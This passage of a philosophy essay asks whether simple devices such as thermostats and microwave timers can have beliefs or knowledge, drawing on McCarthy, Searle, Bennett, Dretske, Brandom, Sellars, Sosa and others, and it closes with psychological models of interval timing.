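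McCarthy also distinguishes whether an ascription is legitimate, which is supposed to depend on the machine, from whether it is useful, which depends on what the speaker already knows. In notes on Dennett, McCarthy (1977) compared the relation between mental concepts and neurophysiology to that between chemistry and physics. Chemistry describes substances, so the comparison suggests that mental concepts likewise describe the system they are applied to, and not only the person applying them.

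But one of McCarthy's own cases blurs the division. If somebody cuts the wires between the thermostat and the furnace, the strip still bends as the room cools, but the furnace doesn't come on. He wanted to say that the thermostat still knows whether the room is too cold, because this would help whoever comes to repair it. His justification, which he called an excuse, was that we may describe what is on the wall as a broken temperature control system and not just as a collection of parts.

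An identical thermostat lying in a hardware shop drawer would have a strip that bends in the same way, but it wouldn't be part of a broken heating system, because nobody has installed it yet. If the thermostat on the wall knows that it's cold and the one in the drawer doesn't, the difference comes from what people take each to be part of. McCarthy could say that both know, but then a belief needn't guide anything the device does, and it becomes difficult to explain why an ordinary wall thermometer has no beliefs. More plausibly, he could say that a belief is a state that would guide behaviour if the device were connected as its makers intended. That would give a definite answer, but it would make what the thermostat believes depend partly on its makers' intentions.

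### "That hunk of metal on the wall"

Searle quoted McCarthy's sentence about thermostats as evidence against the research programme behind it. He wrote that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that implies otherwise is false. He acknowledged that he was asserting this without argument, but he asked readers to think for a minute about real beliefs, which he said can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, rational or superstitious. He also objected that if the thermostat has beliefs then "the mind is everywhere", and a theory with that consequence can't explain what distinguishes a mind from a liver.

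Searle retold the story in a later book, in a passage that Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints. He recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy listed the same three as in his paper, but with "just right" in place of "OK". Searle said he admired McCarthy's courage.

McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, answered that Searle had misunderstood him and that he had never said telephones, light switches and calculators believe things. He held that we should ascribe beliefs only where that is the best way to express what somebody knows about the system, and that thermostats are sometimes such systems. For example, you might tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. The child already understands being fooled and can use that to predict what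 will happen.

The candle example shows that the ascription is useful to the child, but Searle never denied that such talk comes naturally. McCarthy's other reply, which compares thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1, goes further. We wouldn't need a number system if we only ever dealt with empty sets and single objects, but once we have one, it includes 0 and 1. Mathematicians have good reason to include them, because arithmetic would be much clumsier without them. For the comparison to work, a theory of belief would also have to become clumsier if it left out thermostats, and McCarthy doesn't show that it would. Dennett's gradual series comes closest to an argument for this, but it has the weakness already described.

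McCarthy also has trouble excluding the light switch. His economy criterion excludes stones because they do nothing. But a light switch does something, so one could say that when it is up, it believes somebody wants light and has the goal of providing it. This is silly, and nobody would learn anything from it, but McCarthy conceded that people studying thermostats learn almost nothing from the three beliefs either. If only usefulness separates the two devices, then Searle is right that the line depends on the observer.

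Searle's own demands are too strong, though, if we take them all seriously. A dog probably has no superstitious or dogmatic beliefs, yet Searle himself thought it natural to ascribe mental states to dogs. His fear that an observer could treat even hurricanes as mental is also exaggerated. In the letter to Dennett, McCarthy observed that objects that owe nothing to design or natural selection almost never have a nontrivial interpretation in terms of beliefs and goals. Searle's objection calls for a condition that depends on the thing itself and excludes thermostats.

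### One mechanism or many

Jonathan Bennett (1993) offers such a condition in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. He agrees with Dennett that explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires brings out patterns that a physical explanation misses, and he wants to make this a requirement. Under his unity condition, we may explain what something does by its beliefs and desires only if this unites episodes that otherwise have nothing relevant in common.

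A sea creature might wave its tentacles and then bring them to its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical. Once we know that one kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, it adds nothing to say that the creature wants food and thinks there is some nearby. Another animal might sometimes run, sometimes swim and sometimes climb, after a smell on one occasion and a sound on another. The only thing these cases have in common is that the animal can do something to get food and moves in a way that tends to get it. We can't describe this pattern without mentioning food, and Bennett thinks that entitles us to say the animal is thinking about food.

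This would work only for an animal that is never wrong, so Bennett adjusts it. To an animal with those senses, each situation must seem similar to situations where food is available, and the animal must do what would probably get the food if it were there.

A thermostat fails the condition because it works the same way every time, with the strip bending until the contact closes. Bennett suggests that people who feel it is simply wrong to ascribe thoughts to thermostats may be responding to this. A microwave's countdown fails for the same reason, since pulses lower a number until it reaches zero and the power goes off. The person in the kitchen passes easily. Someone who thinks it's cold may shut the window, put on a jumper or complain, and may have come to think so from shivering, from frost on the glass or from what somebody said. Unity is a matter of degree, but Bennett thinks some things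 are too low to be on the scale at all.

He doesn't rule out machines on principle. He might well accept Dennett's improved thermostat, which can see and hear signs of the cold and responds by buying fuel and checking the weather stripping.

McCarthy could partly reply with his remark about thermostats in general. No single mechanism covers all of them, and he might say that the three beliefs unite them. Dennett makes a similar point about spark plugs, which can be built in many ways as long as they do the same job in the engine. But alarm clocks can also be built in many ways, and Dennett predicts what they do without giving them beliefs. When many different constructions share one function, we need a word for the function, and we already have the word "thermostat". Bennett seems to have the stronger argument here, because he is asking about variety in what a single thing does, which an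 ordinary thermostat lacks.

Dennett's view is close to Bennett's. Bennett quotes him as writing that without a great deal of complexity nothing could be an intentional system "of any interest", and would change this to a *genuine* intentional system. Dennett in effect answers with the gradual series again, in which the thermostat is the least interesting member. Both agree about how thermostats behave, so their remaining disagreement is largely about whether the word "belief" should apply to something so simple.

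### Who connected the strip to the switch?

Bennett's condition concerns how a thing behaves, while Dretske's concerns why its inner states have the effects they do. Because beliefs can be false but information, as Dretske defined it, can't, he had to explain how a state that normally indicates something could be wrong. He took up this problem in a 1986 paper on misrepresentation and a 1988 book.

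A state can misrepresent only if its function is to indicate something and it sometimes occurs when that thing is absent. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" misrepresents a half-empty tank because its function is to show how much petrol there is. A tree may grow two rings in one year after a drought, but the rings don't misrepresent its age, because recording age isn't their function. Only a person who relies on the ring count to tell the tree's age makes a mistake.

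Dretske also requires that the state guide behaviour because of what it indicates, and the thermostat fails this requirement. The bend in its strip indicates the temperature and closes the switch, but it closes the switch because an engineer put the contact there. The engineer chose the strip because its bend indicates the temperature, so what the strip indicates helps explain the switching only through what the engineer knew.

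By comparison, a dog can learn to run to the kitchen when the microwave beeps. The beep means nothing to the dog at first, but its owner always feeds it shortly afterwards, and the inner state that registers the beep comes to send the dog running. The state acquired this effect because it had indicated food, and nobody had to know this and rewire the dog. If the owner later heats up a wheat bag for a sore neck, the dog still comes running, but it is wrong about there being food.

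Dennett rejects the idea that learning makes this difference. Bennett reports that Dennett argued against Dretske at length and based the content of an animal's states on what natural selection designed them for. If we discount the thermostat because somebody else arranged its wiring, we would also have to discount every response an animal inherits, since natural selection arranged those before the animal was born. The same objection applies to learned responses. The dog learned about the beep because food is rewarding to dogs, and it didn't choose to find food rewarding.

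This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that only learned states can be beliefs, but a weaker defence of the thermostat. Natural selection has no beliefs, so if an animal's inborn responses involve knowledge of its surroundings, that knowledge must be the animal's. Any knowledge involved in the thermostat's responses can be credited to the engineer who understood that a bent strip means a cold room.

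Bennett approaches the dispute by considering prediction. Suppose we have seen an animal get food by running, swimming and climbing. If its abilities had come together by accident, we would have no reason to expect it to dig when digging would work. Bennett thinks we would have a reason if evolution had kept the abilities that brought in food, or if the animal learned from experience what brings in food. He adds that one form of special creation would also do. So he could accept the improved thermostat in Winnipeg even if engineers had put in every connection. Dretske could accept it only if the thermostat had made some of its connections itself, for example by starting with several sensors and coming to rely on those that had detected the cold accurately.

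### What would count as a mistake?

When the child holds a candle under the thermostat, the heating turns off even though the room is cold. McCarthy would say that the thermostat wrongly believes the room is too hot. One could equally say that it correctly believes the air at its sensor is hot, or just state the physical fact that its strip is bent.

Bennett discusses the same difficulty in an animal that snaps at both flies and windblown bits of bark. It may be mistaking the bark for flies, or it may want any small dark thing, in which case it makes no mistake. He would settle this by looking at the rest of its behaviour. If it also catches flies in other ways and ignores every other chance to eat bark, then it was after flies and mistook the bark for them.

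A thermostat has no other behaviour to look at, so we have to turn to the people who use it. Its owners want a warm room, and by that standard the candle makes it go wrong. If someone put the same model in an incubator to keep the air around the sensor at a steady temperature, it would be right to switch off near a candle. McCarthy (1983) copied a similar case from the instructions for an electric blanket. If the blanket's control is left on a window sill in a cold draught, it will "think" that the whole room is cold and overheat the bed. The control is right about the temperature at the window sill, and we call it wrong only because the sleeper cares about the rest of the room.

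Dennett accepts this dependence on users. He imagines an American vending machine that accepts quarters and also, by mistake, Panamanian quarter-balboas. After some years somebody moves it to Panama, where its owners want balboas, and from then on it accepts quarters by mistake, though nothing inside it has changed. Dennett thinks that our own thoughts get their content in much the same way, with natural selection in place of the owners. Bennett replies that we can say so simple a machine makes no errors and still find errors in animals, whose behaviour is rich enough to supply the standard. The same answer suits the thermostat, because its owners can say everything they need to about the candle by calling it badly placed.

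Bennett also doubts that the vending machine has a goal. If its goal were to collect coins, it would have to do something to get them, and it just waits. A thermostat has something like a goal, because it acts to bring about a certain temperature and keeps the heating on longer if somebody opens a window. The microwave falls in between. It keeps the power on until the timer reaches zero, and if the cook opens the door, it pauses the count so that the soup can still get its full 90 seconds. But nothing in the oven registers whether the soup is getting hot, so if the magnetron burned out, the timer would still count down to zero.

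In the oven built for 60 Hz but running on a 50 Hz supply, the number 37 is wrong as a count of the seconds left but right as a count of pulses in groups of 60, because 2,220 pulses remain. We read it as seconds only because of the recipe and the habits of cooks.

"Direction of fit", which Searle lists among the things that real beliefs have, gives a further reason to doubt that the number is a belief. If I believe that the soup is hot and it isn't, my belief is at fault, but if I order hot soup and it arrives cold, nothing is wrong with my order. The number in the timer works largely like an order, since it makes the oven go on heating for that long. A cook who takes the soup out with 37 still showing has cancelled the rest of the order, rather than shown that the timer was mistaken about the future.

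The time of day on the same display can be wrong, as it was all over continental Europe in March 2018, but the countdown doesn't depend on it. The oven's best candidate for a belief may be the signal that the door is shut. This signal represents a fact about the door, it would be wrong if the switch stuck, and the power stays on only while it lasts. It meets the definition of a belief-like state at least as well as the thermostat's "too cold" does, if we let the designers decide what the signal is for. It also fails Bennett's and Dretske's conditions for the same reasons as the thermostat's state, since it is a single mechanism and somebody else wired it. If the switch did stick, the oven would have no other way to detect whether the door was open, whereas a person who suspects that it is open can look.

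## Does it grasp what it reports and have reasons for it?

Suppose someone gives a good wall thermometer a voice. You ask it how warm the kitchen is, and it correctly answers "nineteen degrees". You then ask a friend in the next room how warm it is there, and she also correctly answers "nineteen degrees". You would normally say that she knows the temperature. Do you have any less evidence that the thermometer knows it?

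The two answers alone give you no reason to say that your friend knows the temperature and a thermometer doesn't. One possible difference is that your friend has beliefs and a thermometer has none. But a person could have beliefs about the temperature and otherwise be just like a good thermometer. Armstrong's comparison suggests that this person knows the temperature, because he required only that the belief depend on the facts as a good reading does. Anyone who thinks knowledge takes something more needs to explain what it is.

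In practice you would have more than one answer to judge by. If you ask your friend how she knows, she may say that she has just looked at the dial, or that she is guessing from how cold her hands are. If you tell her there is ice on the inside of her window, she will probably withdraw her claim that it is nineteen degrees. The thermometer will keep announcing "nineteen degrees" whatever anyone says. The American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom built a theory of understanding on this difference.

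### A parrot that says "That's red"

In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, the first chapter of *Articulating Reasons* (2000), Brandom compares a thermostat that turns on the furnace at 60°F with a parrot trained to say "That's red" when it sees something red. Both reliably sort what is around them by responding to some things and not others. So does a lump of iron, which rusts in some surroundings and not in others. Brandom agrees that a person who reports something red, unlike the parrot, understands the report, but he thinks we learn nothing from this until somebody explains what understanding is.

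He takes his explanation from Sellars. People understand a claim if they can use it in reasoning, which means telling what follows from it, what it follows from and what it rules out. The parrot doesn't treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green", or as following from "That's scarlet". Brandom (2018) later described the same ability in terms of commitments. Making a claim commits the speaker to it, and understanding the claim means knowing what else it commits the speaker to, what would entitle the speaker to make it, and what is incompatible with it.

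Take the claim "it is 19 degrees in here". A person in the kitchen can connect it with many others:

- It follows that the room is colder than the thermostat's setting of 20, that the water in the jug won't freeze, and that a guest in a thin shirt may want a jumper.
- It would follow from the room's having been at 17 an hour ago and having warmed by two degrees since.
- Ice on the inside of the window would count against it, as would a second thermometer showing 25. A candle burning under the first thermometer wouldn't show that the claim was false, but it would remove the reason for believing it.

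When the room cools to 19 degrees, the thermostat turns on the heating. This could be described as reasoning from "it is 19" to "heat the room", but the device can't take any other step. It can't conclude anything about the water in the jug from the temperature, and ice on the window would make no difference to it. Its switch can't be on and off at once, which slightly resembles treating two claims as incompatible. But this means the thermostat never has a conflict to resolve, while a person who has said both "19" and "25" has to withdraw at least one of them.

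This test requires no training in logic, so a four-year-old can pass it. "It is 19 degrees, so the butter will spread" is a good inference because of what it says about temperature and butter, though no rule of logic leads from the first half to the second. Sellars and Brandom call such steps material inferences and count them as part of understanding the words. They see no need to make the inference logically valid by supposing that the speaker silently added "if it is 19 degrees, the butter will spread".

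It follows that nobody can have just one concept. A talking thermometer that can only announce temperatures doesn't even have the concept of temperature, because its announcements never serve as premises. Sellars held that having the concept of green requires "a whole battery of concepts", including some grasp of the conditions in which one can tell a thing's colour by looking. This seems to make it impossible to learn a first concept. Sellars replied that children acquire separate habits of response over a long period, and that these amount to concepts only once children have enough of them.

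Brandom requires mastery of "at least some" of a concept's connections, so how many are enough is open to argument. Engineers could make the thermometer add "so it is below twenty" whenever it announced nineteen, but that shouldn't impress anyone, since the second phrase would be as much a recording as the first. It would be more impressive if the device stopped relying on its sensor after somebody mentioned the candle. Such a device would be some way along Dennett's gradual scale from the thermostat to the person, and Brandom's test doesn't draw a sharp line there either. But an ordinary thermostat clearly fails the test, as does a microwave, in which the number 37 leads only to 36.

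### Recognising your own reliability

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars argued that to express knowledge, a speaker must both understand their report and have a reason to trust it. He considered the view that someone who says "This is green" expresses knowledge if they tend to say it when, and only when, they are looking at something green in standard conditions. He compared this to the "thermometer view" that the philosopher H. H. Price had criticised, and thought it left two problems to solve.

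First, the report must have authority, meaning that it deserves to be believed. On this proposal, its authority can only consist in other people being able to infer from it that something green is there. A good thermometer meets this requirement, because we can infer the temperature from its reading. Second, the person making the report must recognise its authority. They must know that their saying "This is green" is a sign that something green is present, so they need some idea of the right conditions for judging colours. Sellars called this second requirement the decisive hurdle. Only the person reading a thermometer could meet it, not the thermometer itself.

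People can also treat each other as instruments. White (2009), in *On treating oneself and others as thermometers*, describes using someone's beliefs as more or less reliable indicators of the facts, and asks whether we should treat our own beliefs the same way. Suppose you think the kitchen is at 19 degrees and your friend thinks it is at 23. If you view yourself and your friend as an outsider would view two thermometers, you can't reasonably prefer your own figure unless you already had some reason to think yourself the better judge. White finds this hard to accept as a general policy, though he thinks the consequences may be less bad than they seem. Unlike the talking thermometer, your friend can at least wonder how good an indicator she is, as Sellars's second hurdle requires.

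Sellars wrote, in a sentence that the philosopher John McDowell quotes, that to call a state knowledge is to place it "in the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than to describe it empirically. If he was right, Dretske's probabilities can measure how well a reading tracks the temperature, but no probability, however close to 1, would mean that the thermometer knows the temperature.

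Requiring me to know that my own colour reports are reliable looks circular. To know this, I seem to need a record of earlier occasions when I said "green" and the thing was green. But if I didn't yet know that my reports were reliable, I didn't know on those occasions that the thing was green. Sellars answered that I need only know now that those things were green. As a child I may have said "green" out of habit, without knowledge, but I can remember the occasion and use it as evidence today. This removes the contradiction, but it sets a high standard for knowledge. It implies that a child who correctly says "green", and who can reason perfectly well about colours, doesn't know that the thing is green until she has some idea of her own reliability.

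### Mr Truetemp

In *Theory of Knowledge* (1990), Keith Lehrer described someone very like the human thermometer in the opening puzzle. While operating on Mr Truetemp, an experimental surgeon implants a tiny device in his head without telling him. The device measures the temperature and gives him accurate beliefs about it. Truetemp is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so often, but he never checks his thoughts against a thermometer. One day he thinks that it is 104 degrees Fahrenheit, and it is. Lehrer concluded that Truetemp doesn't know this, because he has no idea whether such thoughts are correct.

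Truetemp understands his belief about the temperature by Brandom's test, since he can infer that he should drink some water and that it won't snow. But he has no reason for the belief, so he fails Sellars's second hurdle. The case is a problem for reliabilism, the view that a true belief is knowledge if it comes from a reliable source. Truetemp's source is highly reliable, so if Lehrer is right that he doesn't know the temperature, reliability is not enough for knowledge, even when we add belief and understanding.

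Some reliabilists answer that Truetemp does know, since most people have no idea how their eyes work and can still know what is in front of them. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because people who can't explain vision have still found, many times a day, that the cup they see is there when they reach for it. Truetemp could make a similar check by buying a thermometer. After he had compared his thoughts with it for a few weeks, even Lehrer should agree that he knew the temperature. The device in his head would be no more reliable than before, so something else must have changed, most likely that he now has a reason to trust his thoughts.

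Alvin Goldman, who did much to develop reliabilism, suggested a stricter version, in which a belief isn't justified if the person could have used another reliable way of thinking that would have led them to give it up. Truetemp could have reflected that people don't normally find exact temperatures in their heads, and he would then have suspended judgement. This condition excludes only people who have overlooked grounds for doubt, so infants, who can't reflect in this way, don't need reasons for their beliefs. But it implies that a Truetemp too dull to find his thoughts strange would know the temperature when a more thoughtful one wouldn't.

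Another suggestion is that the ability must belong to the believer, and that Truetemp's belongs to the surgeon. But people with cochlear implants, which send sound signals directly to the nerve, know who is talking to them, so it can't matter much that a surgeon put the device in. A better version is that Truetemp has not yet connected the device's output with his other ways of finding things out. Again, a few weeks with a thermometer would change that.

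Sellars and Brandom disagree about cases like this. Elsewhere in *Articulating Reasons*, Brandom allows that someone who can't give any reason may still know, provided others can recognise them as reliable. He insists only that such cases be exceptions among people who generally give and ask for reasons.

Lehrer expected his readers to share his verdict. Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg (2008) gave students a version of his case in which a falling rock, instead of a surgeon, alters a man's brain so that he is always right about the temperature. The students were more willing to say that he knew the temperature after reading about someone who predicts a coin toss from a special feeling, and less willing after reading about a chemist who learned from a leading journal that mixing two floor cleaners gives off a poisonous gas. The researchers concluded that such verdicts are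 too unstable to use as evidence.

Jennifer Wright (2010) also found that verdicts on the temperature case shifted with the order of the stories, while those on the coin and the chemist did not, and that people were less confident about the verdicts that shifted. Adrian Ziółkowski (2021) repeated the original experiment and did not find the effect, so it may not be real. Even without an order effect, the surveys give little support to Lehrer, because a fair number of people are willing to say that the man knows. The thought that Truetemp would gain something by checking a thermometer doesn't depend on their answers.

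### Sosa's grades of knowledge

Ernest Sosa's view partly supports both sides. He said that, in a sense, a supermarket door "knows" when someone is approaching, and a heating system "knows" when a room has warmed past its setting. He called this servo-mechanical knowledge, after servomechanisms, devices that regulate themselves by feedback. He ranked it below the knowledge of animals, which he ranked below the more reflective knowledge that people can have. The quotation marks around "knows" suggest he meant only that these devices act as if they know, and he later defined the two higher grades so that both depend on belief.

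In *Sosa versus Kornblith on Grades of Knowledge*, Carter and McKenna explain the definitions with an archer. Her shot is accurate if it hits the target and adroit if it shows her skill. Sosa calls it apt if it hits the target because of her skill. If one gust of wind blows the shot off course and another blows it back, it may be accurate and adroit, but it isn't apt. Similarly, a belief is apt if it is true because of the believer's competence, and animal knowledge is apt belief. The name is a little misleading, since most of what people know about the room around them is animal knowledge too.

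Reflective knowledge requires the believer to have some grasp of this competence as well. In 2007 Sosa gave a short formula:

K⁺p ↔ KKp

Here K stands for animal knowledge and K⁺ for reflective knowledge. Someone knows reflectively that p if and only if they have animal knowledge that they have animal knowledge that p. In *Knowledge, Reflection, and Action*, Sosa (2015) mentions people with blindsight, who say they see nothing in part of their visual field yet correctly judge what is there. If such a person is unaware of this ability, the resulting beliefs have what Sosa calls animal standing but are not reflective knowledge. The same is true of Truetemp's beliefs before he checks his thoughts. On this account, reliabilists are right that he has animal knowledge, and Lehrer is right that he lacks reflective knowledge.

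Hilary Kornblith, a persistent critic of Sosa, objected that reflective knowledge defined in this way is just "animal knowledge twice over". If I know that it is 19 degrees and also know that my eyesight is good, I have two pieces of knowledge about different subjects, but they don't have to be different kinds of knowledge.

Carter and McKenna reply that Sosa has always required more than the formula suggests, including some knowledge of how the belief came about. Their defence rests mainly on a requirement he added a few years later, that the higher-level belief must guide the lower one. An archer may have an accurate opinion of her range but ignore it when she decides whether to shoot. A better archer shoots only when she judges that the target is within range. Similarly, a believer guided by a view of their own competence will treat a reason to distrust that competence as a reason to doubt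 the belief. Your friend does this if she stops relying on the wall thermometer when she notices the candle under it.

Guidance adds something that two unconnected beliefs lack, but it is less clear that it makes a new kind of knowledge. An engineer could give a thermostat a second sensor and a circuit that ignores the first one whenever the two disagree by more than five degrees. One part of the device would then monitor and govern another, but we would not credit the thermostat with reflective knowledge. Sosa can explain why, because on his view the monitoring must itself be a competent belief. But then everything distinctive in the higher grade of knowledge comes from belief and competence, which the lower grade already includes, together with a monitoring structure that an engineer could build. Kornblith could accept all of this and still say that there is only one kind of knowledge.

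The two sides also disagree about a man who looks at a real barn in a district full of convincing barn fronts. He correctly believes that it is a barn, but he could easily have been looking at a fake. Sosa at first said that the man has animal knowledge without reflective knowledge. Kornblith found this arbitrary, because if the nearby fakes don't spoil the man's eyesight, it is hard to see why they should spoil his judgement of it. Carter and McKenna answer that judging one's eyesight requires being able to tell whether one is in a good place for seeing barns, while seeing a barn well does not. This is a reasonable defence, but Sosa has since given up the verdict. According to *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective*, a survey of his work, Sosa's 2021 book gives the man reflective knowledge too, because the man is entitled to assume that conditions are normal.

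Even if the grades differ only in degree, the higher one might be worth having if reflection makes people more accurate. Kornblith cites evidence that it often doesn't. For example, the colours of campaign materials affect how trustworthy people find a politician, and people who reflect on such judgements tend to invent respectable reasons for them. Carter and McKenna reply that the question is still open, citing studies collected by Declan Smithies, including one in which people solved problems better when they put their reasoning into words.

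Grimm (2014), in *The Value of Reflection*, examines another of Sosa's arguments. Sosa wrote that a "mere thermometer reaction" to one's surroundings can't be the best human knowledge. If you ask yourself whether you really know something and can only answer "Who knows?", your belief falls short. Grimm points out that this applies only to people who ask, and that they can often settle the doubt more simply. If you wonder whether the car keys are still by the toaster, you can go and look, without forming any view about the reliability of your memory or your eyes. Grimm does think that people who reflect gain a kind of autonomy over what they believe, but he regards this as closer to a moral value. If he is right, we have a reason to admire reflective people without denying knowledge to everyone else.

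### Infants, dogs and people who won't explain

A baby who crawls straight to the cupboard with the biscuits seems to know where they are, which is a difficulty for any view that knowledge requires reasons. Sellars accepted that infants have sensations, but he held that nobody is aware of any fact before learning a language. He thought it misleading to picture a small child as an adult in a strange forest at night, dimly aware of a world already divided into things and facts. His argument implies that parrots, babies and thermostats are all unaware of facts, and, as Brandom notes, it doesn't essentially depend on the difference between a sentient animal and an artefact that merely responds.

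That is hard to believe of babies and dogs. The dog that runs to the kitchen when the microwave beeps can learn that the beep doesn't mean food on days when its owner is heating a wheat bag. It changes its behavior in response to evidence against there being food, which the thermostat never does with the candle. The dog can't state its reason, but making the material inferences Brandom describes is a practical skill, and it isn't obvious that having some of that skill requires language. Grimm cites psychological research suggesting that animals "from mice on up" can grasp what causes what.

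Kornblith holds that knowledge is a natural phenomenon that we should study by looking at how animals cope with their surroundings. *Conocimiento como respuesta mecánica al ambiente, acoplamiento y reflexividad* (Alarcón Zambrano and Álvarez Osorio, 2021) sets out his reply to Brandom. He imagines a society whose members never give reasons, perhaps because they consider it bad manners to ask for them. A visitor who asked one of them for directions to a hotel would hardly doubt that the person knew the way just because the directions came without a justification. Kornblith argues that if these people know things without giving reasons, animals can too.

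Kornblith's example shows that a person can know something without offering reasons for it, but not that a person can know something without having reasons. The locals presumably know that they have lived in the town for years, and they would stop directing people to the hotel if they saw it burn down. They could pass every test Brandom sets except being willing to discuss their reasons. To show that a creature can know something without such abilities, Kornblith has to rely on his animal examples, such as a cat that spots its prey and works out how to catch it.

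Alarcón Zambrano and Álvarez Osorio think his standard is too loose, because it counts any organism that is well adapted to its surroundings as a knower. They also object that the standard depends on the history of the species. If lightning struck a swamp and produced an exact copy of a human swimmer, the copy would have no such history and so would know nothing, which they find very hard to accept. They propose three levels. The lowest is a mechanical fit with the environment, which they don't count as knowledge, and a thermostat would presumably belong there. The second is basic knowledge from reliable mechanisms, which people share with other animals. The third is reflective knowledge, which they reserve mostly for experts who are thinking about theory.

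The boundary between the upper two levels of Sosa's scheme, animal and reflective knowledge, doesn't neatly separate people from other animals. Sosa allows a person's view of their own competence to be unconscious, since otherwise hardly anyone would have reflective knowledge during ordinary activities like making breakfast. But Grimm observes that young children and dogs probably monitor their own senses unconsciously too, so they would have reflective knowledge with little effort. If Sosa instead required conscious reflection, most of what adults know would count only as animal knowledge.

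All this counts against requiring reasons for all knowledge. It is more plausible that some responsiveness to evidence is enough for the knowledge we share with dogs, and that reasons matter when somebody questions a claim and wants to know whether to rely on it. An ordinary thermostat meets neither standard. A fictional robot could easily meet both, since its author need only write that it saw the dust on its casing, concluded that months had passed, and changed its mind when it found a calendar.

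Adults can be in Truetemp's position too. The person in the kitchen may say the soup has been in for about a minute and a half only because it feels that long, and may be no better able than Truetemp to explain where the figure came from. They say "about" because, unlike Truetemp, they have compared such guesses with clocks all their life and have some idea how far to trust this one.

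## Knowing how much time has passed

The person in the kitchen could also have answered the question about the soup by counting under their breath after pressing start, or by looking at a clock and remembering that they began at ten past. In each case we might say they know how long it has been, but they would rely on different abilities.

Measuring a duration means keeping track of something that changes at a regular rate, as the oven does when it counts mains cycles. Estimating it means inferring a figure from the available evidence, such as how much of the washing-up is done. Feeling time pass is an experience, such as the feeling that a long wait is dragging. Being able to find out how much time has passed may require only a clock and the ability to read it.

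A patient who wakes from a general anaesthetic has felt no time pass and may not know how long the operation took, but can find out from the clock on the ward. Someone in a dull meeting may feel that it has lasted for ever and still judge correctly that it has been about twenty minutes. The oven measures time well, but if the power fails for an hour, it cannot determine afterwards how long it was off.

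### "Do you know the time?"

When a stranger asks whether you know the time, you say "yes" and then look at your watch. The philosopher Andy Clark, in *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), thinks the "yes" is literally true. You know your phone number even while thinking about something else, because you can bring it to mind when you need it, and you can get the time from your watch just as easily. On his view, the person and the watch together know the time.

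Clark and David Chalmers had argued for this view of the mind in 1998 with a story about two people who want to visit a museum in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and can't retain such facts, so he writes them in a notebook, which he carries everywhere and consults without hesitation. Clark and Chalmers held that Otto believes the museum is on 53rd Street before he opens the notebook, just as Inga believes it before she recalls it.

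According to Wheeler, in *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind, or what Calvisius Sabinus got Right*, what Otto knows depends on whether his notebook is part of his mind. If it is, he knows where the museum is before he looks, but if it is only a tool, he knows how to find out. Most of us are a little like Otto in relying on outside records. Wheeler cites an experiment in which people typed forty pieces of trivia into a computer, including the fact that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. Those who expected the computer to delete the statements remembered more of them afterwards than those who expected it to save them.

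*Natural-Born Cybogs*, Metapsychology's review of Clark's book, objects less to the watch than to Clark's next step. Clark imagines a device that gives its wearer instant access to reference books, perhaps by projecting the words onto the retina, and argues that the wearer could say "yes" when asked if they know what an unusual word means. The reviewer replies that knowing the time is crucially different from knowing what a word means. Brandom's test suggests that this is because someone can read out a definition without being able to reason with the word, whereas anyone who reads 4.40 off a watch already understands what follows from its being 4.40.

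The watch example has its own difficulty, because the time on the watch changes every minute but nothing in the wearer changes until they look. If Clark is right, they come to know that it is five o'clock when the watch moves from 4.59 to 5.00, even if they go on reading and miss the five o'clock bus. Clark could answer that people also miss appointments they know about. But someone you remind of an appointment will often say "I knew that", and nobody says this after looking at a watch. If the stranger had asked whether you knew the time without looking, you would probably have said no or guessed, so the original "yes" makes more sense as an offer to find out.

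Wheeler also discusses Kenneth Aizawa's example of Otis, a student who gets an A in chemistry by smuggling note cards into the exam. His tutor fails him because he found the answers without using the abilities the exam was meant to test. Looking at a watch would likewise be cheating in a psychologist's timing experiment, which tests how well people judge time without one.

### Counting pulses in the head

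Psychologists use the term interval timing for judging durations of seconds to minutes without a clock. The best-known model of it, which Michel Treisman proposed in 1963 and John Gibbon, Russell Church and Warren Meck developed in the 1980s, works a lot like the oven:

1. A pacemaker in the brain gives off pulses at a fairly steady rate.
2. When the interval begins, a switch closes and lets the pulses into an accumulator, which adds them up.
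3. When the interval ends, the switch opens and the total passes into working memory.
4. The person compares this total with totals remembered from earlier intervals, such as the ones they learned to call "a minute".
5. If the difference is small as a fraction of the remembered total, they judge the two intervals to be equal.

If a remembered minute is 600 pulses and the person accepts anything within 10 per cent, then 570 pulses (5 per cent short) count as a minute and 450 (25 per cent short) don't. An engineer decided how many pulses the oven should treat as a second, but a person has to learn from experience how many make a minute.

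People's errors in judging time grow in proportion to the interval, a pattern called the scalar property. When people can't count the seconds, the standard deviation of their judgements is typically between 10 and 20 per cent of the interval. At 15 per cent, someone asked to say when 60 seconds are up would have a standard deviation of 9 seconds, so about two-thirds of their attempts would fall between 51 and 69 seconds, and about one in twenty would miss by more than 18 seconds. For a six-second interval, the standard deviation would be 0.9 seconds.

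Randomly spaced pulses alone would not produce this pattern, because early and late pulses would partly cancel out and the percentage error would shrink as the interval grew. If pulses arrive at an average of ten a second, the total after six seconds averages 60 with a standard deviation of √60, about 7.7 or 13 per cent. After 60 seconds it averages 600 with a standard deviation of √600, about 24 or 4 per cent. Most of the error must therefore come from something that stretches or shrinks the whole interval by the same fraction. The pacemaker might run fast on some occasions and slow on others, or the person's memory of a minute might be off.

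Counting under one's breath makes people more accurate by dividing a long interval into short ones. If each counted second is independently off by 15 per cent, the errors over 60 counts mostly cancel, leaving a total error of about 0.15 × √60, or 1.2 seconds. Experimenters often give people something else to say or do to prevent this counting. But counting can't correct a pace that is wrong throughout. In the 1930s the physiologist Hudson Hoagland had his wife, who was ill with influenza, count to 60 at what felt like one number per second, and she counted faster when her temperature was higher. In the 1960s Alan Baddeley found that divers counted more slowly after cold dives. A pacemaker that speeds up with warmth would explain both results, but other effects of temperature on the brain might explain them too.

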